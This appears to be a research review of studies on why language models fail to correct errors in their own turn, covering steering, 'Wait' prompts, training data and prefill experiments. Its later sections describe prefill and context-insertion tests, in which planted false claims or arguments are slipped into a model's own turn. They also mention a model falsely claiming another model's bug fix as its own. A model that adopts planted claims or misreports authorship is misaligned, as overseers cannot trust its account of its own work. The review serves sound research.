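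For example, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that Tsui had trained further solved 36.3 percent of the school problems when the error was in its own turn and 55.6 percent when it was in the user's. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.363/0.556, or 0.347, which means that it solved about 35 percent fewer problems when the error was in its own turn. A value of 0 means that the turn makes no difference, and 1 means that the model corrects none of the errors in its own turn. The value is negative if the model corrects more errors in its own turn than in the user's.

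Dividing by the accuracy on user errors is meant to exclude errors that the model lacks the knowledge to fix, but a ratio can make a small difference look large. On the hardest dataset, the original Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 2.0 percent of the time when the error was in its own turn and 18.1 percent when it was in the user's, which gives a gap of 16 points and a blind spot of 0.89. Claude Sonnet 4 had a larger gap on the school problems, 32 points (65.5 against 97.4 percent), but a blind spot of only 0.33.

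The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across the 14 models and three datasets. The table shows the average accuracies behind this figure and the effect of adding the word "Wait" after the error.

| Dataset | Error in the user's turn | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics, inserted mistakes | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
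| Mistakes another model made | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Individual results vary widely around the averages, although Tsui describes the blind spot as consistent across model families and sizes. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6 percent of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4 percent. On the school problems, Scout corrected only 24.0 percent.

The effect also appears in closed models and outside mathematics. The average blind spot was 52.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Four open models had an average blind spot of 62.8 percent on puzzles about logical deduction and tracking objects.

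Accuracy on user errors is an imperfect baseline, because a model that starts a new reply can solve the problem from scratch without noticing the error. Deference to the user could have the opposite effect and make the model correct fewer user errors.

### Too few corrections in the training data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. People who write or rate these examples favour polished answers, so few examples contain a mistake that the assistant then fixes. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on". The median example contained none in five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, while the medians were 30 and 170 in two large collections of text from reasoning models.

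These counts make the contrast look larger than it is, because they appear to be totals per example, and reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers. Words such as "but" and "however" also have many uses besides correcting a mistake.

Stronger evidence comes from a training experiment in which Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces. The model's average blind spot fell by 76.0 percent, from about 0.90 to 0.22. More than 98 percent of the traces came from non-mathematical sources, while the test problems were mostly mathematical, so the model seems to have learned to correct itself more often rather than to have learned new mathematics.

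Most of the drop in the blind spot came from the model getting better at correcting errors in its own turn, but part came from it getting worse at correcting users. On the school problems, its accuracy rose from 1.9 to 36.3 percent on errors in its own turn and fell from 65.2 to 55.6 percent on user errors. If accuracy on user errors had stayed at 65.2 percent, the blind spot would have been 0.44 instead of 0.35.

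Tsui also ran a control on a version of the same data with less error correction, and concludes that error correction accounts for a large share of the improvement. However, the remaining solutions still included working through multiple-choice options and eliminating the wrong ones, which resembles making and correcting mistakes.

Reasoning models, which learn from far more of this material, show little or no blind spot. DeepSeek trained versions of Llama on about 600,000 reasoning traces, and their average blind spot was 84.1 percent lower than that of the Llama models Tsui compared them with. On two of the datasets, the larger version did slightly better with errors in its own turn than in the user's turn, but the smaller one still had a blind spot of 0.49 on the trivial questions.

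Exposure to corrections in training is not always enough to make a model correct errors in its own turn, though. Qwen3 models use the same weights to answer with or without a thinking stage. When the error was in its own turn, Qwen3-32B averaged 89.4 percent accuracy in thinking mode and 4.5 percent without it. Its training had evidently taught it to correct itself, but only in thinking mode.

The ability to correct errors seems to arise before chat training. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from Essential AI, tested 40 partly trained versions of the open model OLMo-2 on six tasks. In 231 of the 240 combinations of version and task, the model overcame at least one inserted error, and in 154 it overcame at least one of its own. One success per combination is a low bar, but the result fits Tsui's view that ordinary fine-tuning leaves an existing ability unused.

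*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tracks the word "wait" through the training of many open models. Of 14 models whose starting versions lacked the word, 13 began to use it after fine-tuning on reasoning traces. In OLMo-3, its frequency rose from 0.04 to 4.03 uses per thousand tokens during a middle stage of training that included such traces. These findings support Tsui's claim that the habit comes from training data.

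They fit less well with his suggestion that rewarding right answers also teaches models to correct themselves. Kou and colleagues examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct results. All 18 started from versions that did not use "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet 17 of the models still almost never used the word. A model might correct itself using other words, so the count of "wait" is only a rough measure of self-correction.

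### The conversational-role direction

Tsui next looked for the difference between the two turns inside the models. He recorded the internal activations at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's. Subtracting one from the other and averaging over many errors gives what he calls the conversational-role direction:

*d* = average of (*h* in the model's turn − *h* in the user's turn)

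Here *h* is the list of numbers that represents the model's state at that token. From the middle layers onward, directions calculated from different datasets were more alike than expected by chance, so *d* does not just reflect the subject of the questions.

To test whether the direction *d* affects behaviour, Tsui left the error in the model's turn and subtracted a multiple of *d* from the activations at one layer. This makes the activations more like those the same error produces in a user's message. He calculated *d* from the school problems only and used it on all three datasets. The table shows accuracy when he subtracted three times *d* and when he used a random direction of the same size instead.

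| Model and dataset | No steering | Role direction | Random direction | Error in the user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trivial questions | 13.6% | 48.6% | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 1.9% | 25.8% | 1.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, another model's mistakes | 2.0% | 13.4% | 2.2% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trivial questions | 55.9% | 63.3% | 59.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, school mathematics | 19.0% | 31.4% | 19.1% | 89.5% |
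| Qwen2.5-7B, another model's mistakes | 14.1% | 20.5% | 14.5% | 57.6% |

Steering raised accuracy in every row, and only Qwen's gain on the trivial questions was too small to distinguish from the random control. On the school problems, steering closed 38 percent of the gap between the two turns for Llama and 18 percent for Qwen. The transfer to other datasets is good evidence that the direction affects correction in these two small models.

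However, the effect required a change much larger than the real difference between the turns. Subtracting *d* once, which matches that difference on average, raised Llama's accuracy on the school problems only from 1.9 to 3.4 percent and lowered it on the trivial questions from 13.6 to 9.1 percent. The role difference at this one layer and token therefore can't explain most of the blind spot, although the model may also use role information elsewhere.

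It is also unclear what the direction represents. When Tsui subtracted five times *d*, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn and then corrected the error, as if a user had just finished speaking. The direction may therefore encode whether a new reply is due as well as whose text came before.

Other work has had less success finding an internal signal. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that models corrected their own claims more often when those claims were relabelled as someone else's. However, a probe of the final layer could not predict which errors a model would correct.

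### Adding "Wait"

Adding "Wait" after the error and letting the model continue cut the average blind spot by 89.3 percent without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The error stayed in the model's turn, so a model can correct text in its own turn once something prompts it to reconsider.

"Wait" does not seem to work by making the error look like the user's. Tsui found that the word moved the activations along the role direction by 0.09 times *d* in Llama and 0.01 times *d* in Qwen, far too little to have much effect by that route. He suggests that models learn in pre-training that such words often come before a second look. The measurement covers only one layer, so it doesn't completely rule out a change of role later in the model's processing.

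*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* reports that after "Wait", OLMo-2 sometimes said that the earlier reasoning was wrong and sometimes carried on. It did about as well when it named a mistake as when the researchers had written "Wait, I made a mistake" for it, and otherwise about as well as with no added words. Suppose a model names a mistake on 60 percent of problems and solves half of those, but only 20 percent of the others. Its accuracy after "Wait" would be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 38 percent.

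On this account, the main obstacle is detecting the error. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for four older open models. Inserting statements of low confidence steered the models away from wrong solutions, but they were poor at detecting when they needed such a warning. Even when given the location of the error, they solved fewer than 40 percent of the problems.

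Self-Correction Bench contains only wrong answers, so it can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one. Kou and colleagues compared correct and faulty partial solutions and let the model decide whether to write the word. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" after 73.7 percent of the faulty solutions and 25.4 percent of the correct ones. The word was therefore some evidence of an error, which it can't be when it is added to every answer.

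### A new turn with the same author

Tsui's comparison changes the error's position in the conversation as well as whose turn it is in. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (Jeon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that starting a new reply matters even when the error stays in the model's turn.

The researchers took solutions in which reasoning models had made their own mistakes, cut them off partway and added a short text. Adding "Wait" or "turtle" within the model's turn did little better than adding nothing. When they ended the model's turn and put the same text in a new user message, the model reached the right answer much more often. The faulty reasoning was still in the model's turn, so a change in who appeared to have written it cannot explain the improvement.

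This could explain part of the blind spot Tsui found, since the errors he put in the user's turn also come just before a new reply. But some of the benefit in Jeon and colleagues' experiment may have come from getting the model to finish. They limited the total length of each solution, and many of the original attempts reached the limit before finishing. Ending the turn also closed the model's thinking stage, and the instruction in their full method was "Resolve this concisely."

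The results with a higher length limit support that reading. At the original limit, the full method averaged 59.8 percent accuracy on three models, against 35.7 percent for the better of two methods that promote words such as "wait" within the reply. When the researchers doubled the limit, the figures were 62.2 and 57.2 percent, so the advantage of a new turn shrank from 24 points to 5.

A cleaner version of Tsui's experiment would put the same error either at the end of a completed model turn or in the user's turn, and follow it with the same neutral user message. The model would start a new reply in both cases, so any remaining difference would more likely reflect who the error was attributed to.

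### A spectral account

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) proposes a mathematical explanation that does not depend on authorship. It treats an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and asks whether it grows or fades as the model writes. After 50 steps, a disturbance multiplied by 1.02 at each step would be about 2.7 times its original size, while one multiplied by 0.98 would shrink to about 36 percent of it.

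A model's state consists of many numbers, so matrices replace the single multiplier. For each step, a matrix *J*ₜ describes how a small change in one state affects the next, and the product of these matrices describes the whole passage:

*F* = *J*₁*J*₂…*J*_T

The spectral radius ρ of *F* is the size of its largest eigenvalue. When *F* is applied repeatedly, disturbances die out if ρ is below 1, and some grow if ρ is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the error then persists and makes its own continuation look plausible.

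The argument assumes that each token's state equals the previous token's state plus an update, that one step can enlarge a disturbance only by a limited amount, and that *F* has a single leading eigenvalue. The first assumption is wrong for these models, which are transformers. A transformer applies such updates from layer to layer at a single token. The next token starts from its own input and draws on earlier tokens through attention.

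The theory also assumes the difference it is supposed to explain, because it represents a user's error as fixed text and the model's error as a disturbance inside the network. In Tsui's experiment, both errors are fixed text that a researcher wrote.

Its explanation of "Wait" has a further problem. Petrova and Vejsiu define a word's strength, κ, as the size of the change it causes in the model's state, relative to the state and the change together. They claim that the word triggers correction when

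κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

They put κ for "Wait" at about 0.243. If ρ is 0.95, the threshold is 0.05/1.95, about 0.026, and "Wait" easily exceeds it. But a model with ρ below 1 should have no blind spot for "Wait" to remove. For Llama-3-8B, they estimate ρ at 1.31, which makes the threshold negative, so any word would exceed it. They call the threshold vacuous in this range and say that reinforcement learning must first lower ρ. Yet Tsui's "Wait" worked on ordinary models without further training. Their proof is also faulty, because they derive that κ must be below the threshold but conclude that it must be above.

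Petrova and Vejsiu estimated ρ for four text models and several image and video generators:

| Text model | Estimated ρ | Measured blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.31 | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.22 | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 0.81 | 9.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.74 | 7.4% |

The results match the prediction, but the two models with low values are both reasoning models. Any difference between reasoning models and ordinary ones, including the training data that Tsui points to, would fit these four models equally well. A more informative test would compare models with similar training but values of ρ on either side of 1.

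The paper also argues that reinforcement learning makes self-correction possible and supervised fine-tuning does not. But one of its examples of reinforcement learning is the distilled DeepSeek model, and such models learn by supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning on Tsui's 5,306 traces also reduced the blind spot. Overall, the spectral explanation is much weaker than the training-data explanation.

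### Errors that models make themselves

Inserted errors allow a controlled comparison, but they may be unlike the errors a model makes on its own. For example, a model that reliably answers 1 + 1 = 2 would rarely write 3. Tsui therefore collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's turn. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of cases, depending on the model and the source of the problems. On mathematics problems from one benchmark, the rates were about 6 percent for two Qwen models and 10 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Without the hardest competition problems, they were 10 to 13 percent.

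The blind-spot formula isn't useful here because Tsui selected mistakes that the models had failed to correct. Accuracy in the model's turn is therefore zero by definition, and any success in the user's turn gives a blind spot of 1. He instead treats the 4.3 to 10.8 percent as the minimum share of errors that the models knew enough to catch.

Even that share may not come entirely from the change of turn, because Tsui did not measure how many of the errors the models would have fixed on a second attempt in their own turn. The models still failed to fix about nine in ten of these errors when they appeared in the user's turn. They may have lacked the necessary knowledge, or failed to spot mistakes that come from their own way of reasoning.

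No published work appears to have measured the blind spot in the newest models. Later papers sometimes rely on Tsui's 64.5 percent figure without repeating the test. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), for example, cites it as a reason to have a model review its work in a new session.

The closest recent evidence concerns agents that use software tools. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) had 12 models resume tasks just after an agent had made a real mistake, such as changing the settings on the wrong phone line. Most of the mistakes came from a different model, but they appeared in the record of the work the new model was continuing. Without help, the 12 models together corrected about 2 percent of the mistakes, and the best model, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 21 percent.

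Telling the models that an earlier action was wrong barely changed these rates, whereas "Wait" had a large effect in Tsui's experiment. GPT-6.1-sol corrected the error 21 percent of the time after such a notice, 27 percent when told where the error was and 43 percent when given a repair plan. Some failures were unavoidable, since 15 of the 129 errors were impossible to fix and the researchers found no fix for another 57. In customer-service tasks without a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74 percent of runs but corrected it in only 24 to 37 percent, depending on how much help it had, so failing to notice errors was not its main obstacle.

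Dokme and colleagues did not attribute the same mistakes to another agent, so their results cannot show whether current models still have a blind spot. Adding that condition to their benchmark would test for the blind spot on realistic errors while keeping the task and the available repairs the same.

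## Whether an uncorrected error is being defended

A model that leaves an error in its own reply may be defending it. It may also have missed the error, treated the reply as finished, or reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong one. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues separately recorded whether a model names an error and whether it reaches the right answer, which helps distinguish these cases.

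### Repeating a wrong claim under another label

Chen and colleagues used a format common in software agents, in which the model writes its reasoning in marked "thought" blocks. They added a thought with a false intermediate result, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and let the model continue for two turns. They kept only the tasks on which the model had not said the claim was wrong, so the results can't show how often models fail to point out errors in general.

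The researchers then asked the model to check its reasoning and explicitly identify any wrong intermediate result before giving a final answer. The baseline included only this request. In the other conditions, the researchers repeated the false claim word for word just before the request, as a user message, a calculator's result or a memory entry in a system message. The first copy stayed in the model's thought, so the experiment added a second copy under a new label rather than relabelling the first.

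The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and task type, with 30 tasks in each. The tasks were school arithmetic, specially written ordering puzzles that take several steps to check, and multiple-choice ordering puzzles from a public benchmark. A reply counted as a correction only if it explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The table shows how often replies corrected the claim.

| Model and task | Request only | Claim repeated by user | Repeated by tool | Repeated as memory |
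|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0.0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, arithmetic | 76.7% | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, arithmetic | 66.7% | 73.3% | 66.7% | 90.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, arithmetic | 30.0% | 96.7% | not available | 96.7% |
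| Phi-4, arithmetic | 20.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, arithmetic | 53.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, written puzzles | 0.0% | 80.0% | 56.7% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, written puzzles | 0.0% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice puzzles | 66.7% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

In ten of the 12 combinations, at least one repeated copy raised the rate significantly, and the largest gain in each ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. The two exceptions, GPT-OSS-20B and the multiple-choice puzzles, started from high rates that left little room for improvement. Nine combinations still showed a significant gain after correction for the number of comparisons. In a smaller check, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 named the error every time, even without a second copy.

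Putting "Wait," before the user's copy gave a lower correction rate than the bare claim in eight combinations, an equal rate in two and a higher rate in two. The word had a large effect in Tsui's experiments, but there it appeared in the model's own reply, which the model then continued.

### Controls on Qwen2.5-72B

Chen and colleagues ran further controls on Qwen2.5-72B's arithmetic tasks to find out which part of the change mattered.

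| What the model reads after its original thought | Names and rejects the claim |
|---|---|
| Request to audit its reasoning | 16.7% |
| Claim repeated in another thought, then the request | 23.3% |
| Claim in bare brackets, then the request | 33.3% |
| Claim in a neutral wrapper, then the request | 40.0% |
| Claim in a system message with a nonsense tag, then the request | 30.0% |
| Claim in a system message tagged as a note, then the request | 50.0% |
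| Claim in a system message tagged as memory, then the request | 70.0% |
| "Previous thoughts may contain errors", no second copy | 3.3% |
| "Intermediate arithmetic may be wrong", no second copy | 0.0% |
| "Restate intermediates, then verify", no second copy | 23.3% |

Repeating the claim inside another thought added only 6.7 points, which was not significant, so the extra copy and its position just before the request can't explain most of the gain from the memory entry.

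The researchers attribute the 30-point gap between the neutral wrapper and the memory entry to the role label. However, the memory entry adds both a system message and the word "memory". The system message did no better than the neutral wrappers when it used the nonsense tag, which suggests that the word matters more. On this model, the gain over a neutral wrapper came from how the prompt described the source, rather than from the system role alone.

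The label "memory" doesn't clearly attribute a statement to someone else either, since an agent's memory can hold notes the agent saved itself. If Qwen stayed silent because it was attached to its own statements, it would be odd for this label to work best at getting it to speak up.

Warning the model to distrust itself did not help much, and two of the three warnings lowered the rate. The warnings replaced the original request, which told the model to identify the error explicitly. The paper prints the warnings only in short form. If the full versions did not ask the model to name the error, that could explain some of its failures to do so.

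The gain also depended on the wording of the request. Across five wordings, the memory entry raised the rate by 31 points on average, and the wording in the main experiment produced the largest gain, 53 points. When the researchers told the model to point out wrong values "by name", the rate was 33.3 percent without the memory entry and 40.0 percent with it, a difference of two tasks.

With 30 tasks per condition, individual figures are imprecise. Qwen's baseline, for example, was 16.7 percent in one batch and 30.0 percent in a later batch with the same settings. Qwen2.5-72B also served as the judge. A second judge agreed with it on 92.5 percent of 200 replies from five models, but on only 82.5 percent of the 40 replies that Qwen had written. Qwen was more lenient in 14 of the 15 disagreements. The memory entry's advantage over the baseline is too large to be due to this noise alone, but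 the differences between similar wrappers may not be.

### Getting the answer right without naming the error

Chen and colleagues argue that the models could check the claim but did not treat a passage of their own thought as a separate statement they could refer to and reject. They call this missing ability "addressability". In their view, models lack it because chat training mostly rewards them for responding to users, tools and system messages, and seldom for responding to their own thoughts. They did not train a model to test this explanation.

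The final answers support the first part of the account. Given only the request to audit its reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B named the false claim in 16.7 percent of the arithmetic tasks but reached the right answer in 76.7 percent, so in at least 60 percent of the tasks it got the answer right without naming the error. Llama-3.3-70B never named the claim and still reached the right answer in 70.0 percent. A model defending 5 × 16 = 96 would presumably have used it, and in most tasks these models did not.

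Getting a model to name the error also did not clearly improve its accuracy. With the memory entry, Qwen's final accuracy rose from 76.7 to 80.0 percent, but Llama's fell from 70.0 to 56.7 percent, even though Llama now named the error in 86.7 percent of tasks. Llama was most accurate when the calculator repeated the claim, with 86.7 percent of its answers correct, yet it named the error in only 3.3 percent of tasks. None of these differences in final accuracy was significant, and samples this small could hide a real gain or loss.

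Chen and colleagues found no clear internal sign of the difference. They trained a simple classifier to predict from Qwen's final-layer activations whether it would name the error. The classifier was right 57.3 percent of the time, no better than always guessing the more common outcome. But it had only 150 examples, and its input was an average over the repeated claim and the request, which left out the original thought. Tsui found an internal difference when he looked at a single token, so the classifier's failure is only weak evidence that no internal difference exists.

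### Adopting a claim from its own thought

Another experiment in the same paper fits the account less well. Chen and colleagues took arithmetic tasks that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly, planted a false claim and counted how often the final answer adopted it. Qwen adopted the claim in 83.3 percent of cases when it appeared in the model's own thought, and in at most 3.3 percent when it came from a user, a tool or a memory entry. Qwen gave the same wrong answer in 3.3 percent of cases with no planted claim, so the outside claims may have had no effect.

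Where a claim appears can therefore change a model's answer as well as what the model says about the error. The paper does not explain why Qwen adopted so many false claims here, even though it reached the right answer in most of the earlier tasks despite a false claim in its thought. The two experiments used different tasks and possibly different closing prompts, and either could have contributed.

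The 83.3 percent does not show that Qwen was defending the claim, because nobody disputed it. A model that continues a calculation normally uses the last result as the next input. The model has more reason to check a result from outside against its own working. But that caution is easy to remove. One instruction to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised adoption of the memory entry from 3.3 to 70.0 percent.

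If a model becomes more attached to a claim as it builds on it, a second copy of the claim should help less when it arrives later. The researchers tested this on Llama by waiting one more turn before repeating the claim. The memory entry then raised the naming rate by 93 points, compared with 87 without the delay. This shows no sign of growing attachment, though one turn is a short delay.

### Continuing a text

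If a model is only continuing a text and doesn't mention an error in it, the error may have made no difference. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took solutions that a model had got right, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. On school mathematics problems, Gemma-2-9B reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 94.5 percent of cases. It corrected the error openly in 1.6 percent and gave a wrong answer in 3.9 percent.

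Wrong answers were far more common when Jia and Mu changed numbers in the same way in harder multistep arithmetic problems, where 64.5 percent of the continuations ended on a wrong answer. Difficulty in working out the right answer independently would make a model follow errors so much more often on hard problems, but a general attachment to its own text would not obviously do so.

The distinction between silent recovery and open correction is much less certain. Among continuations that reached the right answer, the judge called between 4.0 and 89.2 percent silent, depending on which of four instructions it received. Two human annotators classed many of the paper's supposed corrections as silent recoveries.

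Differences between the experiments may explain why these results seem to conflict with the low accuracy that Tsui found on school problems with an error in the model's turn. Tsui's errors continued to a wrong result, so the model had little left to write. Jia and Mu stopped just after the error, which left the model to finish the calculation, and they used only problems that it had already solved.

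Open and silent corrections differ in more than whether the model mentions the error. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) varied the size of errors, how strongly the context suggested that errors would occur, and how much evidence it gave for the right value. Changes that led three older models to acknowledge and fix more errors also led them to fix fewer errors silently, and vice versa. Counting only the errors that a model acknowledges can therefore misrepresent how often it recovers.

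### Checking on request

A model can also continue a text that it would reject if asked to judge it. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, gave reasoning models passages that solved a different question. Most of the models recognised that the passages were irrelevant when asked directly, but the models often continued the same passages when the researchers put them in the models' own thinking.

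In one example, the question is about a polynomial and the inserted thought is about photosynthesis. A model that continues with photosynthesis is not defending an answer about the polynomial, because it has not given one. Short irrelevant passages distracted larger models more easily than smaller ones, even when the models were told to re-evaluate their reasoning.

A model asked to check an answer may still miss the error. Yang and colleagues found that the models they tested were much worse at recognising an incorrect solution than at solving the same question from scratch. Some errors may therefore survive a check because checking is hard.

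Models may also fail to notice their own errors. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Daniel Theron had four open models state their confidence after every step of a mathematics problem. Their average confidence that everything so far was correct ranged across models from 95.1 to 99.9 percent at the first real error, and from 95.5 to 100.0 percent in error-free solutions.

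Theron suggests that writing a step may commit the model to it, but also that the models may be unable to judge the steps or to express their doubts as percentages. Showing a model the same steps in a fresh prompt would help distinguish these explanations, but Theron did not run that test.

The models did not stick firmly to their correct steps. When Theron wrote a confidence of 10 percent in brackets after a correct step, instead of 95 percent, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's continuations that reached the right answer fell from 81.8 to 68.8 percent. If the model strongly favored its own reasoning, it should have kept to those steps despite the low number.

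### Answering a challenge

Chen and colleagues could test whether a model defends the false claim that 5 × 16 is 96 by placing the claim only in the model's thought in one version and only in a memory entry in the other, then having a user say that the answer is 80. If the model kept 96 more often in the first version, that would be evidence that it defends its own claims more.

The difference between continuing a text and answering a new message also helps explain why models readily change a planted wrong answer in one experiment and leave it in another. In Kumaran and colleagues' even-number task, the model usually changed the planted answer, but a new user message had told it that it could, and it had to state a final answer again. In Tsui's trivial questions, the model could stop without giving another answer.

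The two studies also count success differently from Chen and colleagues. In the even-number task, a model had to reply with "My final answer is" and a letter. Under the strict measure, which requires a model to name and reject the error, that reply would count as a failure even if the letter was right.

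## Whether models recognise a prefilled answer as foreign

A prefilled answer is a fair test of ownership only if the model takes it for its own. A model that defends its own answers more than other people's may still drop a prefilled answer as readily as someone else's if it can tell that it didn't write it. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that ownership makes no difference.

### Asking a model whether it wrote the text

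Andy Wang and colleagues asked eight models directly whether they recognised a prefilled answer as foreign. They used harmless choices, such as a wildflower garden or a manicured lawn, and worded each question seven ways. They kept only the questions on which a model chose the same option every time, which left 346 to 673 per model. They avoided factual and moral questions, so a model had little reason to reject an inserted text as false or objectionable.

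The researchers then inserted an argument for the option the model did not prefer. They presented it as unfinished reasoning, the opening of an answer or a complete earlier reply. In the main test, the model had written these arguments itself, on the researchers' instructions, so they were fairly close to its usual style but did not express its usual preference.

After the model had finished its reply, the researchers asked whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often the model disowns inserted text and how often it claims text it generated. A model that always answers "me" scores 50 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 35 percent of the inserted openings and none of its genuine replies, for a balanced accuracy of (35 + 100)/2, or 67.5 percent.

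| What the researchers inserted (Claude Opus 4.5) | Said "not me" | Said "not me" but kept the inserted position | Said "me" but left the inserted position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of an answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better, disowning 89 percent of the inserted reasoning and 66 percent of the inserted openings. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also did better than chance. The other four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3, almost never disowned anything.

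A model that rarely disowns inserted text can still be sensitive to style. Gemma disowned 95.7 percent of the inserted text when the researchers rewrote it in a babyish internet dialect, but only 1.0 percent when they used capitals and exclamation marks, so the style had to be very strange in a particular way.

### How the question changes the answer

The standard question explained that text might have been inserted as an attack. Opus did worse in every condition when the researchers asked only whether it had written every word, and better when they let it reason first or listed signs to look for. With inserted reasoning, its balanced accuracy in this test was 72 percent with the standard question, 86 percent with the list and 96 percent when it could reason first. With a complete earlier reply, it was close to chance with the standard question and between 69 and 72 percent when it had the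 list or could reason first.

No wording of the question worked best in every case. Wang and colleagues also showed models records of coding work that either they or other models had done. On these records, Opus 4.5 scored 80.0 percent with a plain question, but 52.2 percent when it had to reason before answering. The newer Opus 4.6 did better when it had to reason first, rising from 54.3 to 78.0 percent.

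Most experiments on ownership don't test whether models recognise a prefilled answer as foreign. In one test, researchers replaced one of the assistant's replies in an ordinary conversation and had 14 models continue it. The models almost never remarked on the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. Yet when asked, Opus 4.6 could tell original replies from replaced ones fairly well. In a random pair of one original and one replaced reply, it would rate the replaced one as more suspicious about 80 percent of the time.

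Some of this success has little to do with authorship. Wang and colleagues used another model to sort the reasons Opus 4.5 gave for saying "not me". For inserted reasoning, Opus cited an odd format in 97.0 percent of its explanations, mainly a visible thinking tag that it rarely writes when answering a casual question. The researchers used the tag because they could not insert text into the model's hidden reasoning. For inserted openings and complete replies, the most common reason was a mismatch in style.

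Half of the explanations for complete replies also cited a contradiction between the reply and the model's final answer. The researchers asked their question after the final answer, so this contradiction existed only if the model had already abandoned the inserted position. In such cases, the model may have recognised the text as foreign because it had abandoned the position, rather than the other way round.

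Models can also judge authorship by quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim coding work as their own when it had succeeded. Gemini claimed one bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing "I remember the whole thinking process." Planted answers in ownership experiments are usually wrong, so a model that judges authorship this way would disown them more often than it would correct answers.

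### Disowning a text and abandoning its position

How accurately models recognised inserted text as foreign was nearly unrelated to how often they abandoned the inserted position (the correlation between balanced accuracy and the rate of leaving was 0.08 across models and conditions). As the table shows, Opus 4.5 often kept arguing for an inserted opening that it later said it had not written. After a complete earlier reply, the reverse was more common, and in 28 percent of cases it switched to its preferred option and then claimed the earlier reply as its own.

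Whether a model abandoned an inserted position depended mainly on its own preference. All eight models were far more likely to abandon a position that went against their preference than one that matched it. In a further test on Opus 4.5 that included less settled preferences, the model abandoned the position more often when it had chosen the other option more consistently beforehand, but the rate of "not me" responses hardly changed. This fits the explanation that confidence in the content determines whether a model keeps an answer.

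The style of the inserted texts mainly affected whether models recognised them as foreign. Wang and colleagues had four other models reword the texts without changing the position or the arguments. The rewording multiplied the odds of a "not me" answer by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5, but made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. It had only small effects on whether models left the position, and the direction varied by model.

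If the Claude models kept positions because they treated the text as their own, they should have abandoned those positions more often when the text was made to look more foreign. The result is some evidence against an ownership effect on these questions, but it is not conclusive, because a model may recognise a text as foreign only when asked.

A second change to the style is weak evidence in the other direction. When the researchers gave each model five of its genuine replies to imitate while writing the inserted text, Opus 4.5's "not me" rates fell from 34, 35 and 9 percent to 6, 0 and 0 percent. The Claude models also abandoned the inserted position somewhat less often. An ownership effect could explain this, but the text may also have been more persuasive or easier to continue.

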